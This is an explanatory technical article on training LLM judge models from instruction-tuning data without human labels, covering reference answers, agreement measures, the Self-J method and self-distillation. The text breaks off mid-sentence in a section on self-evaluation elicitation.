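# Training LLM judge models from instruction-following data without human labels

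## What a judge model is and what "without human labels" means

A judge model is a language model that takes an instruction and one or more responses, and outputs a score, a preference for one response over another, or a written verdict. Developers use judge models to compare chatbots, choose among drafts, withhold weak answers, and supply the reward when training other models. They usually train a judge on a large number of human assessments. Some researchers have instead derived the training signal from data made for another purpose, chiefly the pairs of instructions and answers used to teach models to follow instructions.

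### Instructions, reference answers and responses

A language model that has only been pretrained continues text and does not reliably answer questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the example of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B continuing the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The output begins with George W. Bush, then moves on to the governor of Florida, a gambling law and the calendar of 2009.

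Instruction tuning corrects this. Developers collect pairs of an instruction x and a good answer y, called instruction-tuning data, and train the model to predict y given x, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The loss, the number that training reduces, is the same as in pretraining except that it skips the instruction's tokens, so the model learns to write only the answers. When someone later uses y as a standard for assessing a new response, y is called the reference answer.

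People write some of these answers and models write others. For *Self-Judge*, Ye and Ng (2024) gathered about 5.7 million instructions from 37 public datasets on everyday matters, coding and academic subjects. The datasets lacked high-quality answers and hiring people to write them would have cost too much, so Ye and Ng had ChatGPT answer the 87,000 instructions they used for tuning.

A tuned model can produce its own response y′ to x, and the judge gives y′ a score z. In Ye and Ng's set-up, z is a whole number from 1 to 10 that covers helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. In machine translation, a simple program can score y′ by counting the phrases it shares with y. That works badly for open-ended instructions, where two correct programs or two good poems may have hardly a line in common, so a language model does the scoring instead.

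### Formats of judging

In pointwise judging, the model scores one response by itself. A typical prompt, such as the one in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), asks for step-by-step analysis and then a rating from 1 to 10. In pairwise judging, the model compares two responses to the same instruction and picks the better one. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) associates pairwise judging with collecting preferences, and pointwise judging with grading and other tasks where the score must be meaningful without a comparison. Withholding weak answers is one of these tasks, since there is only one answer to judge.

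Sorting the scores from a pointwise judge gives a ranking, which is how *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) defines a pointwise ranking. To get a ranking from pairwise verdicts, the results of several comparisons have to be combined. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) ranked five responses to each of 60,000 instructions by comparing every pair, which took ten comparisons per instruction, or 600,000 in total. Pointwise scoring would have taken 300,000 judgments. Pairwise judges also suffer from position bias, a tendency to favour a response because of its position in the prompt, so Shi and colleagues ran each of their accuracy tests twice, with the order swapped the second time.

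Judges also differ in what their prompts contain. A reference-free judge is given only x and y′, while a reference-based judge is also given y. Shi and colleagues compared the two using 11 open models on five sets of response pairs that people had compared. With a reference-free prompt of their own design, the models agreed with the human choice 73.7% of the time on average. Agreement was 79.1% when the prompt included a reference answer from GPT-4o and explicit instructions on how to use it. An older prompt that supplied the same kind of reference with little guidance reached only 74.0%. The gain went mostly to weak judges. Llama-3-8B rose from 72.3% to 77.5%, while Llama-3.1-70B rose only from 85.6% to 85.9%. This makes sense if a model that cannot solve a problem can still often tell that an answer doesn't match the solution.

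The training instructions come with reference answers, but new user questions usually don't, so a judge for everyday use has to be reference-free.

### Judges and reward models

A reward model also assesses responses, but it outputs a single number and nothing else. Developers usually build one by attaching a small extra layer to a language model, which turns the model's internal state at the last token into a score r. They train it on preferences: given the instruction x, someone preferred response a to response b. The loss for one such pair is

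loss = −log σ( r(x, a) − r(x, b) )

where σ is the logistic function, σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)), which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The formula comes from the Bradley–Terry model of preference, which treats σ of the score gap as the probability that a rater prefers a. If a scores two points above b, that probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If a scores two points below b, the probability is 0.12 and the loss is 2.13, so training pushes a up and b down. Only the gap matters, as Lambert points out: add 100 to every score and the loss stays the same. A reward model's 7 therefore has no fixed meaning, whereas a judge that rates from 1 to 10 at least has a scale to answer to.

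*JudgeStealer* (2026) lists two further differences. A reward model usually gives no written explanation, and its criteria come from its training data, while a prompted judge's criteria are in the prompt, where anyone can change them. The two categories overlap, however. Lambert classifies language-model judges as "generative reward modeling", and a judge's score can serve as a reward. The preferences used to train a reward model also do not have to come from humans. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) names human annotators and carefully prompted language models as the usual sources, alone or together.

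### Why human labels are a bottleneck

Human labels cost more than a model's. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimated the cost of one preference between two summaries at $0.67 from a human and $0.06 from GPT-4. Lambert's more recent figures are $1 to over $10 for a human preference and less than a cent for a model's. The two estimates cover different kinds of data, but taken at face value, they imply that a human preference cost about 11 times as much as a model's in 2023 and costs at least 100 times as much now.

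Some tasks also need experts. *Self-Taught Evaluators* (Wang, Kulikov and colleagues, 2024) gives coding and mathematics as examples. In medicine, an oncologist's time can cost up to $500 an hour, according to *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026).

Labels also become outdated because, as Wang and colleagues observe, annotators assessed the responses of older, weaker models, and newer models write better ones. This matters more because good responses seem harder to judge than bad ones. *IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026), which tests how well judge models assess instruction-following, found that judges ranked responses less accurately when stronger models had written them.

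"Without human labels" means that no human score or preference is among the training targets. Someone still has to check the finished judge against human ratings, and Unell and colleagues note that this brings back the expense the judge was meant to save. Their method for choosing which items to send to annotators cuts the number needed by about a third compared with random choice, so most of the expense remains.

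### A ladder of supervision

A method can meet that definition and still depend on human judgment. Lao (2026), in *Position*, makes this point about computer vision, where researchers call a method "unsupervised" if its training images carry no labels. People still chose the images, and photographers had centered the objects in them, so human judgment shaped what the models learned. Lao asks authors to state which parts of a method are free of labels and which depend on human supervision. If we do the same for judge models, we can rank the forms of supervision by how directly they rely on people, with direct human assessment at the top.

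| Rung | What the judge learns from | What still comes from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels | Scores or preferences that people gave | Annotators, and experts for hard tasks |
| Stronger-model scores | Scores or preferences from a model such as GPT-4 | A model that already judges well |
| Stronger-model references | Comparison of responses with a stronger model's answers | A model that already answers well |
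| Automatic checks | A program's verdict on each checkable constraint | Someone to write the constraints and the code |
| Own judgments | Scores or verdicts from the model itself, usually after some filter or correction | Instructions, a judging prompt and a capable starting model |

Training a judge on a stronger model's scores is called distillation. The stronger model replaces the human annotators, and the judge inherits its errors. Real systems also mix sources of labels. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025) describes an early case from 2022, in which Bai and colleagues trained a reward model on a language model's preferences about harmlessness and human preferences about helpfulness.

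Automatic checks are the easiest to trust, but they cover the narrowest range of requirements. A program can count words or confirm that an answer is in a required format. If a response meets three of an instruction's four constraints, its score is 3/4. But a program cannot tell whether a letter of condolence strikes the right tone, and Wen and colleagues recruited 22 students to assess the responses for which no checking script existed. Even the methods that use the least human input still need some. Wang and colleagues use no human preferences in their training loop, but they start from instructions that people wrote.

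A recipe can use no human labels and still depend heavily on a stronger model. Shi and colleagues had a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, write five responses to each of 60,000 instructions and judge them itself. They then trained it to favour the response it had rated best over the one it had rated worst. Their statement that "no external human or AI feedback is required" is true of the judgments, but the model saw a reference answer while making them. DeepSeek-V3, a far more capable model, had written all 60,000 reference answers for about $40. The small model had also been trained directly on those answers before it judged anything.

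The choice of reference writer can matter a great deal. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark on which a strong model compares responses with GPT-4's, the finished model scored 73.1, but the same procedure reached only 44.4 with references from the weaker GPT-4o-mini. The results therefore depend on the reference writer, though by how much is uncertain, because the swap made almost no difference on a second benchmark, Arena-Hard (58.7 against 58.3). Ye and Ng's Self-J, which trains a judge without human scores, also takes its references from GPT-4.

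### Three measures of agreement

Researchers evaluate a judge by comparing its output with a standard, either human ratings or the scores of a stronger evaluator, such as GPT-4, used in their place. The choice of standard matters because a judge that copies GPT-4's mistakes will agree with GPT-4 more than a judge that avoids them. Suppose the standard gives four responses scores of 2, 5, 6 and 9, and the judge gives them 4, 6, 5 and 9.

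Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line when plotted against each other. It runs from −1 (a perfect line sloping down) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (a perfect line sloping up). For the four responses it is 0.91. A judge that gave 1, 4, 5 and 8, always one point too low, would have a correlation of 1. A high Pearson correlation therefore does not show that a judge's 6 means the same as the standard's 6. Anyone who plans to discard every response below some score has to set that cutoff separately.

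Kendall's tau measures only whether the judge and the standard put responses in the same order. It is the number of pairs of responses they order the same way, minus the number they order oppositely, divided by the total number of pairs. Four responses make six pairs, and the judge reverses one of them (the responses that the standard scored 5 and 6), so tau is (5 − 1) / 6, or 0.67. When there are no ties, a tau of 0.6 means that the judge puts four pairs in five in the same order as the standard. A variant called tau-b adjusts for ties. Wen and colleagues used tau-b to measure how well judges rank responses to one instruction when they check its constraints one by one. Human annotators reached 0.755, and the best model tested, Google's Gemini-3-Pro, reached 0.609. Researchers also apply tau to whole systems, by averaging the judge's scores for each chatbot and comparing the resulting ranking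 with the standard's.

Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the response that the standard prefers. In the example it is 5 out of 6, or 83%. Random guessing gets 50%, so Shi and colleagues' 79.1% is closer to chance than it may look. Measured accuracy also depends on how the tester handles position bias. On HelpSteer2, a set of human-rated responses, Wang and colleagues found that Llama-3-70B-Instruct picked the better response 65.5% of the time, averaged over the two possible orders. When they counted a pair as correct only if the model picked the better response in both orders, accuracy fell to 56.5%.

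## Scoring responses against the reference answers in the training data

Training a judge requires scored examples of both good and bad answers, but instruction-tuning data contain only good answers, without scores. Ye and Ng's method, Self-J, has a tuned model answer the instructions again and scores each new response by comparing it with the reference answer. The judge then learns to predict these scores from the instruction and response alone.

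### From a reference answer to a score

Ye and Ng applied the method in the same way to five models: Vicuna-13B, WizardLM-13B, the 13B and 70B versions of Llama-2-Chat, and a Llama-2-13B they had tuned themselves. (13B means 13 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns.)

1. The model writes one response y′ to each of 30,000 instructions that have a reference answer y.
2. The same model rates its own response. The prompt contains x, y and y′, and it tells the model to begin by comparing the response with the reference, then explain its view, then give a whole number from 1 to 10. Call this number z₁.
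3. An embedding model turns y and y′ into vectors, long lists of numbers that represent what a text is about. The cosine of the angle between the two vectors measures how similar the texts are, on a scale from −1 to 1.
4. To put the similarities on the same scale as the ratings, Ye and Ng distribute them evenly over the whole numbers from 1 to 10. This gives z₂.
5. They take the weighted average z = αz₁ + (1 − α)z₂, where α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the self-rating counts.
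6. They adjust the averages so that each whole number from 1 to 10 occurs about equally often in the training set.

Suppose the model rates a response 8, but the similarity is only in the fourth tenth, so z₂ is 4. With α = 0.6, the average is 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 4 = 6.4. The last step ranks this average against those of the other responses. If 6.4 is higher than 72% of them, it is in the eighth tenth and the final score is 8, but the score could be 3 if most of the other averages are higher.

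The final score is therefore a rank, and a 10 means the response is in the top tenth of this model's own responses, however good or bad those are. Spreading the scores evenly gives the judge about 3,000 examples of each score, which helps if the self-ratings bunch together. But each of the five models has its own judge, trained on its own ranking, so a 5 may stand for quite different quality from one judge to another.

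Ye and Ng chose α using 150 responses that already had scores. They tried every value from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and kept the one whose averages correlated best with those scores. For this search they standardised both measures (subtracted the mean and divided by the standard deviation) so that the measure with the wider spread would not count for more than its weight.

### The argument for adding similarity

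Ye and Ng support the use of similarity with a short derivation. Let q(z | x, y′) be the true probability that response y′ deserves the score z, and suppose that the instruction has several possible reference answers y₁, y₂ and so on. The rules of probability give

q(z | x, y′) = Σᵢ q(z | x, yᵢ, y′) · q(yᵢ, y′ | x) / q(y′ | x)

The first factor concerns the score that y′ deserves when the judge compares it with reference yᵢ. The fraction is the weight of that reference. Its denominator is the same for every reference, so Ye and Ng drop it and use q(yᵢ, y′ | x) as the weight. They estimate this quantity from the similarity of the two answers, so a reference that resembles the response counts for more. Suppose someone asks how to speed up a laptop, and one reference recommends removing software while another recommends adding memory. A response about software might earn an 8 against the software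 reference and a 4 against the memory one. If the weights are 0.75 and 0.25, its score is 7.

Instruction-tuning data usually include only one reference answer per instruction, so the sum over reference answers has to be reduced to a single term. Ye and Ng assume that all reference answers to an instruction are similar in quality and affect the score equally, which would allow one of them to represent the rest.

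This does not lead to the formula in step 5. With a single reference, the proper weight is 1 and similarity disappears from the score. If the weight is left as it is, similarity multiplies the rating, whereas Self-J adds the two, although Ye and Ng mention multiplication as an alternative. The assumption also fits poorly with the rest of the argument, because references with equal influence should have equal weights, whatever their similarity to the response. Ye and Ng also give a simpler, more convincing argument that the self-rating and the similarity are both noisy estimates of quality, and their average is better than either if their errors differ.

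### Agreement with GPT-4

The errors seem to differ. Ye and Ng compared each measure with GPT-4's scores on 850 instructions kept out of training, then again after adding AlpacaEval's 805 instructions. The table shows Pearson correlations, multiplied by 100 and averaged over the five models.

| Measure | 850 instructions | With AlpacaEval added |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the reference | 48.25 | 45.35 |
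| Self-rating with the reference | 47.85 | 43.70 |
| Self-rating and similarity | 59.98 | 53.29 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo's rating with the reference | 70.42 | 67.40 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo's rating and similarity | 73.09 | 67.61 |
| Self-rating without the reference | 11.46 | 11.00 |

On the 850 instructions, the two measures are about equally good on average, and combining them gains almost 12 points. An equal mix of two such measures would reach 60 if their correlation with each other were only about 28, so they must measure largely different things. Which measure is better depends on the model. For Vicuna, the self-rating reached 55 and similarity 43, while for the smaller Llama-2-Chat, the self-rating reached 40 and similarity 59. In all five cases, the combination beat the better measure by 5.6 to 8.5 points.

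The self-rating gets most of its value from the reference answer. Without it, the average correlation falls from 47.85 to 11.46, and for the model that Ye and Ng tuned themselves it is 1.23, barely better than random scoring. These models could barely tell how good their own answers were, although they could compare two answers reasonably well.

Similarity helps less once AlpacaEval is included. The gain for GPT-3.5-turbo drops from 2.67 points to 0.21, and similarity lowers the correlation for two of the five models. Ye and Ng chose α on instructions from the same collection as the 850, so some of the gain on those 850 may not carry over to other kinds of instruction.

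The trained judge did better than the scores it had learned from. With access to the reference, its correlation on the 850 instructions was 70.34, about the same as GPT-3.5-turbo's, compared with 59.98 for its training scores. Ye and Ng attribute the improvement to large language models' ability to generalise from noisy data. That is plausible, since errors without a pattern are hard to learn and tend to cancel out over 30,000 examples.

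All the reference-based figures are probably too favorable. GPT-4 wrote the references and saw them when it assigned the scores used as the standard, so a response that repeats one of GPT-4's mistakes could score well both against the reference and with GPT-4.

The exact value of α matters little. On the 150 scored responses, the correlation rose to a peak and then fell as α increased from 0, and most intermediate values did better than either measure alone. Someone with no scored responses could probably set α to 0.5 and lose little.

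### What the method takes from outside

Ye and Ng describe Self-J as independent of other language models and of human annotation. Their experiments nevertheless used four outside inputs, all from OpenAI models:

- GPT-4 wrote the reference answers to the 30,000 training instructions. Ye and Ng preferred it to ChatGPT because its answers were much better, and they stopped at 30,000 because more would have cost too much.
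- GPT-4 gave the 150 scores that they used to choose α. The description of the method calls these scores human-labelled, but the list of datasets names GPT-4 as their source.
- The embedding model text-embedding-ada-002 supplied the vectors for the similarities.
- GPT-3.5-turbo extracted the ratings from the models' explanations, because the models did not always put the rating in the required format.

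Three of these look replaceable. A fixed α would remove the need for the 150 scores, another embedding model could compute the similarities, and a person or a program could extract the ratings. The reference answers look harder to replace, because both z₁ and z₂ depend on them. The claim to independence therefore holds only in the sense that no human or GPT-4 score is a training target.

### How much a reference helps

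Human judgments are a better standard for testing references, and Shi and colleagues used them on 1,385 response pairs from five datasets. Their guided prompt, RefEval, raised the accuracy of 11 open judges from 73.7% to 79.1%. It tells the judge that the reference is effective and factually correct. It then tells the judge to check the facts in each response against the reference, consider how closely each response matches it, and discourage content that goes beyond it.

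Another of their prompts, RefMatch, mainly tells the judge to pick the response more similar to the reference, given what the instruction requires. RefEval and RefMatch roughly correspond to the two measures in Self-J, a rating with the reference in view and a plain similarity. RefMatch reached 77.7%, so matching alone gave the open judges about three quarters of the benefit. When GPT-4o was the judge and used references it had written itself, its accuracy was 86.8% without a reference, 87.6% with RefEval and 84.6% with RefMatch. Telling a judge to look for resemblance can therefore lower its accuracy if it already assesses responses well.

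The size of the gain also varied among the datasets.

| Dataset | Content | Without a reference | RefEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar-Natural | Instructions with a clearly better response | 83.4% | 86.8% |
| LLMBar-Adversarial | The worse response is made to look attractive | 67.8% | 74.9% |
| MTBench | Conversations of several turns | 70.9% | 76.7% |
| InstruSum | Summaries written to detailed instructions | 71.0% | 74.5% |
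| HREF | Mixed tasks, such as extraction and rewriting | 75.4% | 82.7% |

A reference helps with the adversarial pairs, in which the worse response has an engaging tone or neat formatting but departs from the instruction. A judge that can see a plain, correct answer is less likely to prefer the worse response. The HREF figure needs some care because Shi and colleagues left out its brainstorming and open-ended question-answering tasks, partly for being too subjective. A single reference should help least on those tasks.

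Shi and colleagues ran a separate pointwise test, which is closer to how Self-J works because it scores one response at a time. The judges rated each response from 1 to 5, and the higher-rated response counted as the preferred one. Adding the reference answer raised the accuracy of the 11 open judges from 67.8% to 73.6%, about the same gain as in direct comparison. For GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, the average rose only from 80.0% to 81.7%.

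They also tested whether one reference is enough, as Self-J assumes. The judges compared each pair several times, each time with a reference from a different frontier model, and the majority verdict was used. Accuracy rose from 81.4% with one reference to 82.2% with three and 82.3% with five, so using only one loses little accuracy, at least on these datasets.

The quality of the reference had a larger effect, especially for a strong judge. On four of the datasets, Llama-3.1-70B scored 83.2% with no reference, 83.4% with references from the small model Tulu-2-7B, and 85.6% with references from GPT-4o. Qwen-2.5-7B, a much weaker judge, improved from 71.0% to 73.1% with Tulu's references and 73.5% with GPT-4o's, apparently because even mediocre answers contain information that a weak judge lacks.

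### When the reference is wrong

Even GPT-4's answers can be poor references. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) found that 15 of the 40 GPT-4 answers supplied with MT-Bench's mathematics and reasoning questions were either wrong or reached the right result by invalid reasoning. Those questions are hard, and most instructions in Ye and Ng's collection concern everyday matters or coding, so the error rate in Self-J's training data is probably lower, though nobody has measured it.

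Krumdick and colleagues tested how such errors affect a judge. They had financial professionals write 160 questions with reference answers, and added the 40 MT-Bench questions with corrected references. Human experts marked 1,200 responses to these questions as correct or incorrect. Five language models then judged responses using different references. The study measured the models' agreement with the experts using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

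On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the five judges agreed with the experts at a kappa of 0.46 without a reference, 0.69 with a human-written reference, and 0.61 with GPT-4o's own answer, which experts had verified. A reference for a different question made little difference (0.50), but a reference edited to contain an error, with its style unchanged, lowered kappa to 0.21. So a wrong reference can be much worse than none, and correctness seems to matter more than whether a person wrote the reference.

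A judge that can't answer a question gains little from writing its own reference. GPT-4o was tested on pairs of one correct and one incorrect response. On questions it had answered correctly, its kappa was 0.78 without a reference, 0.86 with its own answer as the reference, and 0.92 with a human reference. On questions it had answered incorrectly, the figures were 0.30, 0.16 and 0.83. This is a good reason for Self-J to take its references from outside the model. A second reason is that every self-rating in Self-J is a judgment of the model's own work. Krumdick and colleagues found that judges more often accepted wrong responses they had written themselves, and that a human reference reduced this bias.

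LLM judges do not always accept the reference. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) took questions with short factual answers and replaced each reference with a different answer of the same type, keeping only replacements that contradicted what the judge believed. The judge had to say whether a response matched the reference provided. Half of the responses did, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. On SciQ, a set of science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% with the original references to 49.8% after random swaps, and Llama-3.3-70B's fell from 96.0% to 36.2%. Accuracy fell much less for newer models and reasoning models. GPT-5 fell from 97.6% to 95.3%. The version of Qwen-3-30B that reasons before it answers fell from 99.0% to 85.2%, while the version that does not fell from 98.6% to 49.3%.

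The kind of error probably explains why these results differ from those of the experiment with financial questions, where wrong references did damage because judges evidently relied on them. A random swap can produce an absurd reference, such as one that names someone who never played football as the best goalkeeper. When Lee and colleagues used plausible wrong answers, the drops were mostly much smaller. On a set of general-knowledge questions, Llama-3.3-70B lost 33.4 points after random swaps and 3.5 after plausible ones. Judges seem to follow a reference that looks reasonable and override one that clashes badly with what they learned in training.

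Overruling the reference is useful if the reference is wrong and the judge is right, but it does harm when the judge is confidently mistaken and the reference could have corrected it. The similarity score in Self-J gives some protection because it doesn't depend on the rating model's judgment. This protection is crude, though. Ye and Ng point out that cosine similarity does not really capture differences in meaning, and two long answers that differ in one decisive number may have almost the same vector.

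### When many answers are good

A correct reference can also mislead a judge if it is only one of many good answers. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) asked a judge to find errors in summaries of news articles. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faulty sentences the judge flagged and the share of correct sentences it left alone. Random guessing would score 0.5. The judge scored 0.565 when it saw only the summary. Adding a human-written reference summary did not help (0.552), while adding the article instead raised the score to 0.769. Adding the reference to the article lowered the score to 0.618 and raised the share of correct sentences wrongly flagged from 31% to 70%.

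Kumar and colleagues think that the judge treated anything missing from the reference as unsupported. Two faithful summaries of one article can select different facts, so a true sentence may well be absent from the reference. The same kind of experiment had the opposite result on questions with one correct answer, where balanced accuracy was 0.645 with no supporting material, 0.852 with the relevant background knowledge and 0.919 with the reference answer. Part of that last gain is mechanical, since a correct response to such a question repeats the reference. The finding about summaries comes from one judge and one collection of articles, although Kumar and colleagues found the same thing when they repeated the experiment.

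It is still hard to reconcile with the result on InstruSum, where a reference helped judges choose between summaries. One likely reason the reference helped is that InstruSum's instructions specify things like length, style and focus, so good summaries can differ less. Another is that both summaries in a pair may contain facts that the reference lacks, and a judge that marks both down for this can still rank them correctly.

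Self-J cannot rely on the second effect, because it ranks responses to different instructions against each other. A good poem may have little in common with GPT-4's poem on the same subject, while a mediocre answer to a factual question may repeat most of the reference. With α = 0.6, going from the lowest to the highest similarity adds 3.6 points before the final spreading, enough for the mediocre answer to score well above the poem.

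Averaging does not solve this problem. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) points out that averaging several judges' scores cannot remove an error they all share, such as giving low scores to correct answers that are missing from the references. Self-J computes its self-rating and similarity in different ways, but both use the same reference, so a good answer that differs from GPT-4's can lose points on both.

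## Training the judge to score without a reference answer

Self-J's judge has no reference answer at test time, but its training data include one for every instruction. Ye and Ng therefore also train the judge to score with the reference answer, and use those predictions to guide its predictions without one.

### Learning from the scores alone

The judge's prompt contains the instruction x and the response y′, and asks for a whole number from 0 to 9. (Ye and Ng subtract 1 from every training score z, so each score is a single digit.) The judge gives no explanation. It assigns a probability p to each digit, and the simplest loss is the negative log-likelihood of the training scores, averaged over N examples:

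L = −(1/N) Σᵢ log p(zᵢ | xᵢ, y′ᵢ)

If the judge gives the training score a probability of 0.3, the loss for that example is 1.20. At a probability of 0.6, it is 0.51.

This loss treats the digits as unrelated labels. When the training score is 7, the loss is the same whether the judge puts the remaining probability on 6 or on 0. Each example also has only one score, which is noisy and depends on a reference answer that is not in the judge's input.

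### Adding a view of the reference

Self-distillation extends the loss:

L = −(1/N) Σᵢ [ log p(zᵢ | xᵢ, y′ᵢ, yᵢ) + β log p(zᵢ | xᵢ, y′ᵢ) − γ KLᵢ ]

- The teacher term, log p(zᵢ | xᵢ, y′ᵢ, yᵢ), trains the model to predict the score with the reference y in its prompt.
- The student term, log p(zᵢ | xᵢ, y′ᵢ), is the plain loss from above, multiplied by β.
- The KL term, multiplied by γ, penalises the student for giving the digits different probabilities from the teacher's.

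The teacher and student are the same model with different prompts, so each batch of examples goes through the model twice.

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. With S(c) and T(c) as the student's and teacher's probabilities for digit c, it is

KL(S ‖ T) = Σ_c S(c) log( S(c) / T(c) )

The divergence between the student's and teacher's probabilities is zero if they are identical and positive otherwise. Suppose the student gives the digits 5, 6 and 7 probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, while the teacher gives them 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The divergence is 0.2 log 2 + 0.5 log 1.67 + 0.3 log 0.5, or 0.19. Training then lowers the student's probabilities for 5 and 6 and raises its probability for 7. The teacher's probabilities contain more information than a single label because they indicate that 6 is a reasonable score for this response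 and 0 is not.

The order of the student (S) and teacher (T) in the KL divergence matters. Self-J uses KL(S ‖ T), which encourages the student to concentrate on the scores to which the teacher gives high probability, as *DOPD* (2026) explains. KL(T ‖ S) would instead encourage the student to cover every score to which the teacher gives non-negligible probability.

Ye and Ng don't let the KL term change the teacher directly, so it can only move the student towards the teacher, as *AVSD* (2026) shows for a similar loss. Otherwise, the model could reduce the divergence by making the teacher's predictions more like the student's, which would mean ignoring the reference. The protection is partial because the teacher and student share weights, so any update to the student also affects the teacher.

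The teacher term is there because a model may not know how to use a reference. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) used a similar method to train models to plan trips and serve retail customers, giving the teacher hints taken from a stronger model's actions. Models often had to learn to use the hints, and training the teacher before the student worked less well than training both together. Self-J's judge starts as a pretrained Llama-2-13b that has never been trained to assess responses, so its first predictions would be a poor guide even with the reference. Self-J does not include the penalty that Penaloza and colleagues used to pull the teacher towards the student and keep its behaviour easy to copy.

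Ye and Ng set β to 2 and γ to 0.3 after trying several values. They trained each judge for two epochs (passes through the data) on 30,000 examples in batches of 128, or about 470 updates. They used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. All five judges are built on Llama-2-13b, including the one that assesses the 70B model.

With these settings the KL term can be weak. If the training score in the example above is 7, the KL term pushes the student towards that digit only about 6% as strongly as the student term does. The KL term may still matter over many examples if the errors in individual labels largely cancel.

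### What self-distillation adds

Ye and Ng compared judges trained with the full loss and with the plain loss. The table shows the Pearson correlation (× 100) between each judge's scores and GPT-4's scores on the 850 test instructions.

| Model that wrote the responses | Plain loss | Self-distillation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B tuned by Ye and Ng | 50.35 | 56.94 | 6.59 |
| Vicuna-13B | 50.75 | 56.67 | 5.92 |
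| WizardLM-13B | 49.76 | 53.10 | 3.34 |
| Llama-2-Chat 13B | 62.02 | 64.87 | 2.85 |
| Llama-2-Chat 70B | 59.91 | 61.65 | 1.74 |
| Average | 54.56 | 58.65 | 4.09 |

All five judges improved, though the gains were smaller for the two Llama-2-Chat models, whose judges were already the most accurate. The comparison removes the teacher term and the KL term together, so it is unclear which of them helped. Self-distillation also processes every example twice, so some of the gain may come from the extra training.

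The student cannot fully match the teacher because it does not see the reference. Suppose a response gives a date for a treaty, and the teacher would score it 8 if the reference agreed and 3 if it didn't. A student that gives the date a 60% chance of being right can do no better than assign 8 a probability of 0.6 and 3 a probability of 0.4. Hossain, Kousar and Tourni (2026), in *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning*, proved more generally that the best student matches the teacher's probabilities averaged over the references that might go with what the student sees. Their proof is for the KL divergence with the teacher first. With the student first, the best match is a geometric average, but the student still cannot recover facts that appear only in the reference. This limit is probably why the same Self-J judge reaches 70.34 when it has the reference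 and only 58.65 when it does not.

The averaged probabilities are also the ideal solution for the plain loss, so self-distillation doesn't, in principle, give the student a better target. Any advantage has to come from using limited, noisy data more effectively.

It is also unclear how much of the gain depends on the content of the references. Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, tested this in mathematics, using a frozen copy of Qwen3-1.7B as a teacher to guide a student's solutions word by word. Accuracy rose by 1.8 percentage points when the teacher had no reference, 1.7 when it had the answer to a different problem, and 3.1 when it had a polished solution, so much of the improvement did not depend on the reference. But their teacher reasoned before answering and their student did not, so the teacher could help even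 without a reference. In Self-J, the reference is the main difference between the two prompts. A fairer test of Self-J would be to give the teacher references from other instructions, which Ye and Ng did not do.

Newer judges may gain less than Llama-2-13b, which is a weak model by current standards. In experiments by Hossain and colleagues, self-distillation with worked solutions improved mathematical accuracy by 3.05 points for a 1.7B model, 1.98 for a 4B model and 0.14 for an 8B model. Solving problems is a different task from judging, but Shi and colleagues found that stronger judges also gain less from having a reference in the prompt.

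### From ten digits to a finer score

At test time, Ye and Ng do not take the most likely digit as the score. They multiply each digit by its probability and add up the results:

z = Σ_c c · p(c | x, y′), for c = 0, 1, …, 9

If the judge assigns probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 to the digits 5, 6 and 7, the expected score is 5 × 0.2 + 6 × 0.5 + 7 × 0.3 = 6.1. Another response might get probabilities of 0.05, 0.5 and 0.45, which give an expected score of 6.4. The most likely digit is 6 for both responses, so only the expected score ranks one above the other. Ties in the most likely digit are unavoidable with 850 responses and only ten digits.

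*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared the judge's most likely score with its expected score on pairs of responses, and the expected score was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. In one test, Llama-3.1-8B scored each response separately from 1 to 9, without an explanation, on RewardBench, a set of pairs with a known better response. Its accuracy was 72.2% with the most likely score and 79.3% with the expected score. The most likely scores were tied in 35% of the pairs, and a tie counted as half correct. On those pairs, the expected score picked the better response 69% of the time. Breaking ties therefore accounts for about 6.7 of the 7.1 points gained (0.35 × (69 − 50)).

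In the same study, when models wrote an explanation before scoring, their probabilities became more concentrated on one score, and the expected score was usually less accurate. Self-J's judges output only a digit, so they give users no reasons for a score, but they may rank responses better as a result. Ye and Ng did not compare expected scores with most likely digits, so the size of the benefit in Self-J is unknown.

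*JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) also found that expected scores usually beat the most likely ones, but points out that any single number doesn't show how uncertain the judge is. A judge that is sure of a 5 and one that is split evenly between 2 and 8 both have an expected score of 5.

### Self-Evaluation Elicitation

Self-J uses 30,000 examples to train a judge. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (*Self-Evaluation Is Already There*, 2026) argue that pretrained models can already largely do this kind of assessment, and that a small amount of training is enough to bring it out. Their method, Self-Evaluation Elicitation (SEE), trains a model to answer a question and then predict the scores that an outside judge, GPT-5.4, will give the answer. The judge rates helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, each from 0 to 9.

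Each cycle of training has two phases. The first is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers to each question and training makes the higher-rewarded ones more likely. For an answer in the required format, the reward is

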